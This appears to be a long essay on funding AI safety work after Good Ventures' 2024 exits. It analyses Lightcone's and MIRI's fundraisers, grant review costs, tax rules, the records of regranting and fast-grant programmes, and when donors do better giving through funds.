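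The disagreement was partly about the rationality community, a loose network that grew up around LessWrong and its interest in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI. Many of its members practise what they call decoupling, or judging a claim separately from its associations and the speaker's other opinions. Moskovitz thought this made room for people with fringe views, and he did not want to pay for that. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it came to respect, and that taking an idea seriously did not mean welcoming everyone who held it.

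Habryka wanted Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, regardless of what Moskovitz thought of its community. He argued that AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions people could reach. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't evaluate everyone himself and had disagreed with the outcomes too often to trust other people's evaluations.

By the end of the exchange, Moskovitz and Habryka mostly agreed on what had happened. Moskovitz wrote that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to deal with the areas causing trouble, and Habryka accepted this as a reasonable summary, though he thought the original announcement should have made it clearer. They still disagreed about whether the cuts were wise. An individual donor who already knows the community can avoid much of that dispute, because they can evaluate Lightcone with little extra effort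 and don't need to approve of every organisation around it.

Habryka later made the stronger claim that, in practice, a good project's reputational risk had to be *obviously* low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, some harmless projects also lost funding in the exits because explaining why they were harmless would have taken too long.

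This fits Berger's warning about a higher bar, and Moskovitz accepted, on Habryka's word, that his own decisions had had a chilling effect beyond what he intended. But much of the evidence for the stronger claim comes from Habryka's private conversations, and he was not a neutral observer. His organisation had lost its largest potential institutional funder, and he believed that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were doing harm overall, a view he expected the vast majority of readers to reject.

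The two men agreed that AI safety needed more funders, and Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had made this harder. He had worked on SFF's grant process and on Lightspeed Grants, a fast grantmaking programme, partly to help new donors give. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy declined to pay for this work and discouraged him from doing it.

One commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for SFF's development, since SFF was distributing his money. Habryka conceded that the refusal was not crazy, but said the discouragement had mattered more. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He recalled that other funders had seemed to be arriving when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began backing the field, until FTX collapsed in 2022.

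Habryka doubted that a large new donor could get independent advice from Open Philanthropy while Moskovitz was so important to it. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, that other donors did come to Open Philanthropy. That is some evidence against Habryka's pessimism, though it doesn't show that the new donors funded the areas Good Ventures had left.

### Lightcone after the exit

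Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding part of Lightcone's work before June 2024. *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* describes two Open Philanthropy grants totaling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. After the 2024 exit, Lightcone could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding for LessWrong or the exploratory work either.

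The LessWrong part came to about $1.3 million a year. For comparison, Lightcone's projects other than Lighthaven used about $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the earlier grants, wrote that Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew its support or how much to give, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided. Lightcone therefore lost a good chance of a large grant, but not necessarily the full $1.3 million a year.

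In its first large fundraising drive after Good Ventures' exit, Lightcone Infrastructure sought $3 million from the public and raised just over $2 million. The gap mattered because the mortgage on Lighthaven costs $1 million a year in interest, and Lightcone had put off one of those payments. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund covered it in mid-2025, so Lightcone did not have to borrow against a neighbouring property.

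In 2025, Lightcone spent about $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. Lighthaven brought in $3.2 million from clients and cost $3.6 million, so it needed only about $400,000 in donations. The other projects needed $1.7 million, and the late interest payment accounted for the remaining $1 million.

In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure asked the public for money again. It needed about $2 million to continue much as before and hoped for $3 million. Habryka expected to close the organisation and begin selling Lighthaven unless it received at least $1.4 million in donations or firm pledges. By June 2026, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on one of its donation channels, showed $1,457,155 raised towards the $2 million.

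SFF was the only large foundation still able to support Lightcone, and it could fill only part of the gap. About half of its evaluators usually have to recuse themselves when Lightcone applies because they have friends there. Tallinn helped Lightcone pay for a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, and in return he plans to pay only half of whatever SFF recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million.

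That arrangement reduced SFF's match. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents on each donated dollar, up to $2.6 million in donations, but received 12.5 cents. Even so, donations slightly increased SFF's funding for Lightcone instead of displacing it. A $1,000 gift brought in another $125 immediately and cleared $125 of the advance, which should let Lightcone keep more of SFF's later grants.

It is harder to tell how much good the money did. Lightcone's best evidence comes from surveys in 2020 and 2023, in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work on catastrophic risks, including AI, what had helped them get there. In the 2020 survey, LessWrong cost about $46 per weighted point of impact, compared with $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, including the EA Forum. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer programme, cost less, at $9.

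These figures are rough, as Rose said when he endorsed the general approach. People whom the projects had harmed or put off were less likely to be in the sample. The figures are also averages, while a donor needs to know the effect of an additional dollar. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so extra money may improve it only slowly. Rose guessed that Lightcone's returns diminish perhaps three to ten times more steeply than those of many other grantees, but stressed that he had made the number up. Even a much smaller difference could erase LessWrong's twofold lead over 80,000 Hours.

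But this objection applies mostly to money Lightcone doesn't need to survive. Donations that help keep the site and the campus open protect much of their existing value, while money above $2 million might pay for new writing tools or a video project. The second drive seems to have ended near the point where Lightcone expected to close, so the case for those gifts was stronger than Rose's point about diminishing returns suggests.

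Some people who knew Lightcone well still decided against giving. Mikhail Samin publicly recommended against donating, arguing that Habryka put personal conflicts above shared goals and that LessWrong could run on much less money. A donor who had given $100,000 a year earlier gave nothing this time. They admired LessWrong but were unimpressed by much of Lightcone's recent work, including a website for a report on reforming the Democratic Party. Another couple gave $100,000, about twice as much as the year before, mostly because less of their wealth was tied up in private shares.

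### Why MIRI's fundraiser went differently

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has equally close ties to the rationality community. It held its first fundraiser in six years in the same month as Lightcone's second drive. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and SFF matched $1.6 million of it, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That left MIRI well short of its $6 million goal. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which met the goal, and Moskovitz then gave $10 million.

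| Fundraiser | Goal | Public donations | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, first drive after the exit | $3 million | Just over $2 million in all | Later grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund |
| Lightcone, December 2025 | $2 million to continue, $3 million hoped for | $1.46 million shown on one donation page by June 2026 | SFF match of up to $325,000 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6 million | $1.8 million | $1.6 million match from SFF, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, $10 million from Moskovitz |

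Moskovitz's gift shows that ties to the rationality community did not permanently rule out his support. It is weaker evidence about Good Ventures' policy, because MIRI names Moskovitz as the donor and doesn't mention Good Ventures or a Coefficient recommendation. A few weeks earlier, Lightcone wrote that Coefficient still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to it.

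MIRI's drive also shows that a gap can close soon after individuals have given. In January, MIRI's first count of December donations from the public came to a little over $1.6 million. With the SFF match, this left it about $2.8 million short of its goal, very close to what the anonymous donor then gave. If that donor meant to cover whatever was missing, an extra $10,000 from someone else in December would have reduced the anonymous gift by $10,000, even though the smaller donor had good reason to think the money was needed.

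The earlier gifts did more, because MIRI had to raise $1.6 million from the public to claim the whole match. It had raised only $514,853 before December 25, and received $582,427 on December 31 alone. Donors who gave in that last week could see that part of the match was still unclaimed, and probably brought in close to a dollar of SFF's money for each dollar they gave until the match ran out. This assumes that SFF would have kept the unclaimed money or spent it elsewhere.

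Moskovitz's $10 million then made the question much less urgent. MIRI says it has roughly tripled its reserves and is in a very strong financial position for the next few years. In mid-2026, a donor choosing between MIRI and Lightcone would have been much more likely to fill a funding gap at Lightcone.

### What reopened in October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Berger added an update to Open Philanthropy's original post, saying that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy, but only case by case for the time being. Berger did not think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and expected to find money for the best opportunities whether or not they suited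 Good Ventures.

The gap has narrowed most for digital minds. Longview Philanthropy invited applications in 2025 and again in 2026, according to its *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026). The second round offered project grants, research fellowships and fellowships for people moving into the field, on subjects including AI consciousness, moral status and legal position. Typical grants were expected to range from $50,000 to $2 million, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*. Longview serves many donors, so these rounds don't show how much Good Ventures is giving.

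An individual with $100,000 is therefore no longer one of the few possible funders of a good digital minds project. The gaps left for individual donors are smaller. Someone may need $8,000 for a workshop or a few weeks of work, which is well below Longview's typical range, or may have an idea after a round has closed. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) gives July 24 as the deadline for the 2026 round, so a project that starts in September may have to wait many months for the next one, if there is one.

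Right-of-centre AI policy is harder to judge from outside. Willingness to consider grants case by case is better than general reluctance, but a group can't easily hire staff or plan a campaign on that basis. In its October 2025 appeal, Coefficient still described some of these groups as a possible poor fit for Good Ventures. A private donor can ask a group whether it has approached Coefficient since then and what answer it got. If Coefficient refused on grounds of fit, the funding gap remains, but if it is still considering a grant, the donor's money would probably replace Coefficient's.

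The same advice applies to macrostrategy, where a researcher may need only a year's salary and one medium-sized donor can supply all of it.

The update helped Lightcone much less, because it reopened subjects to funding and didn't name any organisation. Reopening macrostrategy doesn't help a discussion site or a conference venue if the funder objects to the people who run it. Of the AI-related funding gaps from 2024, Lightcone's most clearly remained for individual donors to fill.

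Large funders are still leaving areas. In February 2026, Coefficient began winding down its Forecasting Fund while it was still considering applications for work on using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* states that Coefficient would finish evaluating these applications but expected to fund fewer of them than it had announced. Some of the projects had probably come close to being funded, and individuals could have supported them with little risk of displacing Coefficient's money. But a donor would first want to know why Coefficient was leaving. Good Ventures said in 2024 that its decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work, but the notice about the Forecasting Fund included no similar statement.

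## The case for small, early and fast grants

Large funders also leave gaps in areas they still want to fund, because some grants are too small to justify the work of assessing them.

### What it costs to assess a grant

Suppose a grantmaker spends 20 hours reading an application, interviewing the applicant, calling references, writing up the decision and arranging payment. At $150 an hour, that comes to $3,000, which adds 0.6% to the cost of a $500,000 grant and 60% to the cost of a $5,000 one. The hours and the rate are illustrative, but the work shrinks much less than the grant does. Checking a stranger's track record takes about as long for a $5,000 grant as for a $50,000 one.

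Whether a funder should spend less time on small applications depends on how much the extra hours improve its choices. Compared with a quick look that costs almost nothing, a $3,000 full review of a $5,000 grant is worthwhile only if it makes the chosen projects at least 60% better per dollar, because the funder spends $8,000 to give away $5,000. For a $500,000 grant, an improvement of 0.6% is enough. According to *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, an early small-grants programme put more weight on applicants' motives, judgment and past work because a hefty application process wouldn't have been worthwhile at that level of funding.

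At Coefficient Giving, an hour of staff time is worth far more than $150. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff work on AI there, including a share of the support staff. With more than $1 billion to commit in 2026, they would each place about $13 million, or $7,400 per working hour. At that rate, staff who spent 20 hours on a $5,000 grant could have placed about $150,000 elsewhere in the same time. They would probably place less in an additional hour than in an average one, but even a tenth of the $150,000 would be three times the size of the grant.

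Actual grant sizes mostly fit this picture. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000 outside special rounds such as the one for digital minds, according to Manifund (2025). Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million. But Coefficient has made grants as small as $12,000. It also used to fund people moving into AI safety careers, though in September 2026 that programme moved to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had begun making fast grants earlier that year.

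A donor who has shared an office with the applicant for two years has already done most of the 20 hours of work. The donor knows whether the applicant finishes projects and how they respond when an experiment fails. If reading the plan and discussing the budget takes another two hours, the review adds only 6% to the cost of a $5,000 grant. A donor who has never met the applicant lacks this advantage and will probably be slower than a professional. Small, early and fast grants are therefore mostly suited to donors who work in or close to AI safety, and each of them can make such grants only to the few people they know well.

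### Paying a named person

Many of the smallest grants go to a person instead of an organisation, which is legally awkward for a private foundation. A foundation's grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes is taxable unless it meets the conditions in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. The IRS must approve the foundation's selection procedure in advance. The foundation must choose recipients objectively from a group broad enough to count as a charitable class, and nobody on the selection committee may be in a position to benefit from the choice. The grant must also fit one of a few purposes, such as a scholarship, a prize or the production of a report. Afterwards, the foundation has to check what the recipient did with the money.

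A foundation that makes many such grants can spread the cost of compliance across them. The IRS says one approval also covers later programmes with similar procedures. If the IRS hasn't objected within 45 days of a proper request, the foundation can treat its procedure as approved until it hears otherwise.

The selection rules are a bigger obstacle. A foundation's founder may hear about an excellent researcher who can't pay next month's rent, but one person isn't a charitable class. The foundation also can't send the money to a charity with instructions to pay that researcher, because the charity has to control the selection and make it independently.

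An individual can send the money directly to the researcher. The main drawback is that, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*, gifts to individuals are not deductible. Few donors will ever owe gift tax. The IRS's *Frequently asked questions on gift taxes* lists an exclusion of $19,000 per recipient for 2026, or $38,000 for a married couple. Someone who gives one researcher $30,000 has to report the gift, and the $11,000 above the exclusion counts against a lifetime allowance of $15 million.

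Losing the tax deduction is usually a much bigger drawback than the paperwork. For a donor who itemises and has a 35% tax rate, giving $7,692 to a charity has the same after-tax cost as giving $5,000 to a researcher.

Manifund, itself a charity, offers a way to recover most of the difference. Its *Why self-fund your regranting* invites donors who want to make their own decisions to put money into a regranting budget and recommend grants from it. Regranting usually means giving other people a budget to grant at their discretion, but here the donor and the regrantor are the same person. Manifund handles the fiscal sponsorship and the payment, and asks for 5% towards its running costs. If the donation is deductible, which requires Manifund to have the final say over the money, the researcher would get about $7,300. The arrangement also helps donors with a donor-advised fund, since the researcher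 would otherwise have to find a fiscal sponsor.

### When a few weeks matter

If a project has no deadline and its grant arrives three months late, it usually loses about three months of its benefits. Delay does much more damage when the project can't survive the wait.

Fast grants are probably most often needed to cover a gap in someone's salary. In October 2023, Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was facing a period of job applications. Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that the research could continue, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). A researcher on a work visa may have even less time, because losing a salary can mean having to leave the country, and a later grant may not bring them back. Policy work has deadlines too. If a regulator gives the public 60 days to comment on a draft rule, a funder that takes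 three months to decide can't pay for a response. A new organisation's deadline may be the date by which its founder has to accept or turn down another job.

Waiting for funding also distorts plans when there is no deadline. Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023) describes donors playing "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another will fund a project first. Habryka thought delays were especially harmful to small experiments. Someone who wants to test an idea for three weeks and continue if it works may need two grants. If each grant takes three months to arrive, they wait six months to do a few months of work.

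An applicant in a later thread, *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, cared more about how far a funder overran its stated timeline than about the total wait, because the main problem was uncertainty. By that standard, a friend who offers to "probably help soon" may be worse than a fund that promises an answer in eight weeks and delivers it on time.

The times below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (updated November 1, 2026) and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund themselves. Most are targets or typical times, and none is a measured average.

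| Source of money | Time to a decision or payment |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, open calls for capacity-building and events | Decision within three months |
| SFF, main round | Six to eight months for the round, with payment afterwards |
| SFF, speculation grant | Decision in as little as a week, but with no fixed limit; payment usually within a month of approval |
| Lightcone Commons | About two months planned for the first round; two to three weeks hoped for in 2027 |
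| Manifund regrant | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed |
| Personal gift | However long the donor takes to decide, plus a bank transfer |

The larger programmes have had trouble with their schedules. Applications for SFF's main 2026 round closed on April 22, and the recommendations came out on September 30. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators recommended did not go forward. Lightcone Commons, a grant platform that Habryka announced in July 2026, closed applications for its first round on August 23. By November 1 it had not published a list of grants, although at least one applicant had announced an award.

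A personal gift can arrive months before money from one of these rounds, but perhaps only days before a Manifund regrant. The week Manifund takes starts when a regrantor recommends the grant, though, and the applicant first has to find and persuade a regrantor. A speculation grant requires the same full application as SFF's main round, and an individual applicant also needs a fiscal sponsor. Compared with the fastest programmes, a donor who already knows the applicant therefore saves time mostly on the steps before payment.

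### What became of the grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more small grants than any other programme discussed here, but little is known about their overall results. Habryka, who had worked on grants for both the LTFF and SFF, listed some that seemed particularly good, including $23,544 for twelve episodes of the AI safety podcast AXRP, $82,000 for a year of Robert Miles's videos and other outreach, and $316,000 for an early round of MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors and had reached its tenth round by 2026. These are one grantmaker's favourites, and nobody appears to have published a systematic follow-up of the LTFF's more than 820 grants. Habryka also noted in 2023 that the fund was publishing fewer explanations of its decisions.

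The LTFF wasn't reliably fast either. The applicant who cared about lateness complained that many of its decisions were slow. In 2025, the fund made only about 20 grants, worth $1.2 million in total.

Manifund is much easier to examine, because it publishes the size of each regrant, who made it and often why. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors since 2023, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant on average. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, about half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less. These small grants included $600 towards presenting a poster in Tokyo and $500 for emergency travel to a conference.

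But most of the money went to larger grants. The ten largest, of $50,000 to $200,000 each, made up more than 40% of the $2 million that regrantors gave in that cycle. Some of the money went to organisations that a donor can hear about without knowing anyone in the field. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors, and Lightcone got $135,000 from four.

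Manifund judges its early grants partly by how much money recipients later raised. Its main success is Timaeus, a research group that got its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that its "stake" would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the regranting programme's entire budget to date of $5.2 million.

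This calculation treats a donor like an investor, but an investor who buys a share earns the return even if someone else would have bought it, while a donor makes a difference only to the extent that Timaeus would otherwise have started later, started smaller or not started at all. The 53-fold figure doesn't measure that difference. It is also only indirect evidence that the work makes AI safer, because it measures later funders' enthusiasm for the work.

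Two much smaller grants are better evidence for this niche. After the five weeks that Becker paid for, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model. Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 from Manifund regrantors, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for studying what happens inside AI models. Few large funders would have considered grants that small, so they probably displaced little other funding. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, is a weaker example because it had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors gave it $335,000. Manifund concedes that this makes the grant less exciting.

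The successful grants Manifund describes total about $740,000, or 14% of the money its regrantors have given. It chose most of them with the help of an AI model that ranked the grants in retrospect. A few large successes could justify the whole programme, as Manifund argues, but donors would also need to know what happened to the other 86%, which Manifund's account doesn't cover.

SFF checks its fast grants more systematically, using a process it describes in *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025). About 40 people, called speculators, share a combined budget of roughly $20 million, and each can approve grants alone. Evaluators in the next main round judge how valuable those grants were, and their judgments raise or lower each speculator's future budget. If a speculator is also an evaluator in that round, SFF excludes their scores from the calculation.

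In SFF's example, a speculator with a $200,000 budget makes a $50,000 grant. The evaluators decide that it was worth the same as $33,000 spent on the best opportunity in the round. If Tallinn, who funds the scheme, has set aside enough to triple all such valuations, $99,000 goes back into the speculator's budget, bringing it to $249,000. If the evaluators consistently rate a speculator's grants poorly, that speculator will end up with less to give.

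This is a better test of judgment than a list of successes, because it includes the failures. But the evaluators give their verdict within months, often before the research has produced much, and they come from a small field where many people know each other. The scores therefore measure how well a speculator predicts other grantmakers' opinions more than they measure the effect on AI risk. There also seems to be no public summary of the scores. Speculation grants are not only for emergencies, since an application generally needs one to be guaranteed a place in the main round. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated had received one.

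Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran in 2023 mainly with Tallinn's money, tried to speed up a whole grant round. Grants could range from $5,000 to $5 million, and the application was meant to take an hour or two. Applicants could ask for an answer within 14 days, and those who didn't were supposed to hear within 60. The organisers planned to give away $5 million and distributed about $10 million.

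Habryka later recalled telling everyone within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, but it seems to have taken a little longer. According to an email quoted by one applicant, more than 200 people learned on July 29, 23 days after applications closed, that the time for fast grants was over and that they would get a decision with the main round. Those decisions came in August, which was still quick for $10 million. There appears to be no published follow-up on what the grantees did with the money.

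The programme's first round paid five evaluators $20,000 each and took about eight months of Lightcone staff time. Habryka thought running more rounds would require around $500,000 a year, or 5% of what the first one gave away. A lack of money for this was one of the big obstacles, along with a lawsuit from FTX's bankruptcy estate. Lightcone Commons, which revives much of the idea, charges funders about 5% on top of their grants.

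The best evidence comes from outside AI. Fast Grants, co-founded by the economist Tyler Cowen in April 2020, paid for research on COVID-19 while government agencies were still deciding how to respond. Its founders reported in the online magazine Future (2021) that scientists could apply in under half an hour. The first grants went out within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, typically took 200 to 600 days to decide. In 2020, Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

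The founders say that each of their 20 reviewers worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours. With more than 6,000 applications, that is four to eight minutes of reviewing per application, or at most about three hours per grant made. Review cost very little compared with the average grant of around $190,000.

The founders of Fast Grants later surveyed recipients, and about 80 responded. Of these, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. The founders suspected that most of the first group would have found money eventually. As best they could judge, some quite important work happened about six months sooner. They also accepted that Fast Grants had not changed the timeline for vaccines, the most important part of the response. They could have compared recipients with the thousands of applicants they rejected, but they do not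 report following up with those applicants.

Fast Grants shows that funders can greatly shorten review and still support good science. One grant went to a Yale team that showed saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs, after Yale's own school of public health had failed to fund them in time. But applicants had to be scientists who ran their own research programmes and already worked on COVID-19, so universities had done much of the vetting. A student who wants three months' pay to try AI safety research has no such record, and an eight-minute review of the application won't reveal much. Someone who has worked with the student may know what the application leaves out.

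The episode is also some evidence that individuals will back things institutions avoid. Several people gave Fast Grants more than $1 million each without speaking to the founders, while relatively few organisations contributed. The founders thought the project seemed "a bit weird" and that individuals were more willing to take the risk.

### Friends as grantees

Donors can assess a small grant with little effort when they know the applicant, but they are also more prone to favouritism. A donor who skips the references because they know the applicant loses the check most likely to correct too high an opinion of them. This is partly why Kaufman's worry about turning friendships into funding relationships is hard to dismiss.

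The harm can occur even when everyone is honest. A researcher who hopes for a second gift has a reason to make the first project sound better than it was. Friends of a known donor may hesitate to criticise the donor's ideas, and the donor may find it hard to tell a friend that their plan is poor. People who don't know anyone with money get nothing, however good their work is. Because colleagues, friends and funders overlap so much in AI safety, these effects can reach many people who never ask for a grant.

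Institutions have rules to limit bias from personal connections. According to the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*, a private foundation has to record whether a grantee has a relationship with it that could disqualify the grantee. Manifund's regrantors explain their reasoning in public, and some disclose connections when they do. When giving Lightcone $50,000, for example, Lauren Mangla mentioned working at an organisation that was collaborating with it. Becker acknowledged being heavily influenced by colleagues in forming a favourable view of Lyptus Research, a Sydney group that received $150,000. Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, but it lets other funders discount the endorsement. A private gift between friends usually leaves no such record.

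Fast decisions also leave funders little time to discover problems with a grantee. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher after learning of public statements it found objectionable, but it had already paid the same person a speculation grant.

Another danger is that the best small projects find funding quickly, so the ones still looking have often been turned down for good reasons. Neel Nanda, who gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship through Manifund, argued that this wasn't a concern in that case because funders had overlooked the project. A donor can check by asking which funders have seen the proposal and what they said. If three people who know the subject have declined it on the merits, the donor needs a better reason to fund it than liking the applicant.

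Donors can reduce favouritism by letting strangers apply. The blog Astral Codex Ten does this through its grants programme. For the 2025 round, its author planned to contribute $200,000 and hoped other donors would add $800,000 (*Apply for an ACX Grant 2025*, 2025). Most grants were to be between $5,000 and $50,000, for many kinds of charitable or scientific projects, and Manifund was to handle the administration. But an open call brings back the review work that made small grants unattractive to large funders, and few donors have a popular blog they can use to recruit evaluators.

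A one-off gift of $5,000 carries modest risk, because the donor is spending their own money and will usually lose only that amount if they have misjudged a colleague. Kaufman's objection is stronger when friends routinely ask the donor for money. A donor can avoid much of this problem by recommending the friend to a regrantor, disclosing the friendship and letting the regrantor decide. The donor then never has to turn the friend down, though the friend may wait a little longer.

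## The case for giving through funds or beside a large funder

Much of the case for funds is that someone else is often better placed to choose what to support. A donor who passes a friend's project to a regrantor has already accepted this, and donors with no friends in AI safety have even more reason to accept it. Even Kaufman, who listed the advantages of independent donors, had mostly not used them.

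EA Funds made the fullest recent case for funds when it launched the Transformative AI Fund. It argues that people giving alone rarely hear about smaller opportunities. They mostly see groups with communications staff and established networks, which tend to need extra money least. Grantmakers who have read thousands of applications and followed the results also know what usually goes wrong and can see where other funders have left gaps. A fund also already has a system for checks, payments and reports, while a solo donor takes on nearly the full overhead for every grant.

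The most serious point is that individual donors hear of too few projects, because the well-known groups they do hear of are also the ones where displacement is likely to be high. Even a very diligent donor can have this problem. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) sorts more than two dozen AI safety groups by how much the donor would want to fund them, and they are organisations with public profiles, such as MIRI, Palisade and METR. A search like that may well find the best of those groups, but it would not have turned up Rob Long's five weeks of unpaid research or Neuronpedia's first $2,500.

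EA Funds was raising money when it made this argument, and it concedes that some well-informed, well-connected donors may find better opportunities than a fund would. Its claim to expertise is also open to dispute. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views, because grantmakers spend so little time building organisations or doing technical work. The old fund relied largely on people who did such work most of the week and assessed grants part-time, whereas the new AI fund has a full-time team and no record yet. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, intends to assess the new fund in early 2027, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

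### What a search has to earn

Suppose a donor has $20,000 and 40 hours to spare. The donor can spend the hours finding and assessing one grant, or can give the money to a fund and use the hours to earn more for it. The search pays for itself if

20,000 × r ≥ 20,000 + 40w

Here r is the good the chosen grant does per dollar, divided by the fund's average, and w is the amount an hour of work would add to the gift. The grant has to be at least 1.1 times as good as the fund's average if an hour is worth $50, and at least 1.4 times as good if an hour is worth $200.

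Those figures hold only if every search ends in a grant worth making. If the donor finds something better than the fund only one time in four, and otherwise gives to the fund, the gains from successful searches must also make up for the unsuccessful ones. The table shows how much better than the fund's average the chosen grant must be in this case and some others.

| Search | Hour worth $50 | Hour worth $200 |
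|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, $20,000, always finds a grant | 10% | 40% |
| 40 hours, $20,000, succeeds one time in four | 40% | 160% |
| 5 hours on a colleague's project, $20,000 | 1.25% | 5% |
| 40 hours on behalf of ten donors, $200,000 in all | 1% | 4% |

Forty hours is a realistic figure. Lightcone Commons, Habryka's grant platform, suggests about 50 hours for a funder who wants to pick organisations directly, even though the platform has already collected the applications. It suggests about 10 hours for a funder who only chooses which evaluators to trust, and two or three for one who brings an evaluator they already trust.

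Tax can matter more than the donor's time. Gifts to candidates or directly to researchers are not deductible, so a donor who itemises and pays tax at 35% could give a fund about $30,800 for the same after-tax cost as giving one of them $20,000. To match the fund, the direct gift has to do about 1.6 times as much good per dollar as the fund's average grant if the donor's time is valued at $50 an hour, and 1.9 times as much at $200.

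Other considerations favour the search. An extra $20,000 pays for the next grant on the fund's list, which the grantmakers presumably liked less than the ones above it. If that grant is 80% as good as the average, the thresholds for a deductible gift fall from 1.1 and 1.4 to 0.88 and 1.12. A donor who stays in the field can also reuse much of the first year's work, and one who publishes it saves other people time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he wrote a long public guide to nonprofits after the SFF rounds of 2024 and 2025 and plans a third edition for 2026.

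None of these thresholds is very high if projects differ as much as grantmakers believe. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. Someone who can recognise those few will easily beat the average by 40%. But someone who can't will do worse than the fund however many hours they spend, and donors can rarely tell from a single grant whether they have this skill.

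A fund is therefore the obvious choice for most small donors. According to Longview, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Three hours of research, valued at $50 an hour, would cost more than a fifth of a gift that size. *Donation guide* (2025) similarly recommends a fund to people with less than an hour and suggests that only those with more time look for projects themselves.

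### Which niches survive pooling

A donor who chooses a fund doesn't necessarily give up the advantages of independence. As Kaufman pointed out, funds don't need to convince Good Ventures either. He thought individuals had most of the same advantages over funds that they have over large funders, but whether they do varies considerably by niche.

Donors can pool their research on candidates but not the gifts themselves, because charitable funds may not give to candidates and a political committee faces its own cap.

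Donors can still support lobbying and advocacy through a fund if it has the right legal form. A fund inside a charity has limited room for this work. Lightcone Commons can arrange grants to 501(c)(4) organisations because each funder controls their money until the end of the round, and a separate company handles contracts with recipients that aren't charities.

Pooling works best for subjects that a large funder has dropped. Longview has a fund for digital minds, and the Transformative AI Fund will consider the subject, though it expects such grants to be a small minority. Donors still have to judge each fund. One commenter on Longview's appeal endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but was only barely positive about the digital minds fund, expecting it to support miscellaneous research with no clear plan for making the future go well. Pooling has also helped rejected organisations. For example, the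 EA Infrastructure Fund contributed to Lightcone's late interest payment.

Donors who give through a fund keep only some of their freedom to support work that could harm someone's reputation. The fund is free of Moskovitz's worries about reputation, but it has to consider those of its host and its other grantees. Some funds can at least keep grants private. Longview sends its private funds' reports only to their donors, which it says allows those funds to support confidential projects and riskier ones. The Transformative AI Fund will leave a grant out of its public database if it and the grantee agree that the work needs privacy.

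When a group needs many supporters for legal and political reasons, a pooled fund helps more with the legal ones. Grants from a fund inside a publicly supported charity generally help the group pass the public support test, and they reduce its dependence on Good Ventures. But a politician who looks at the group's funding sees one institution where there might have been 2,000 citizens. Coefficient Giving says its AI team usually advises donors on separate gifts instead of creating pooled funds because policy groups need identifiable funders. A national fund, such as the AI safety fund that the German organisation Effektiv Spenden started in 2024, can preserve some of the advantage of local funding.

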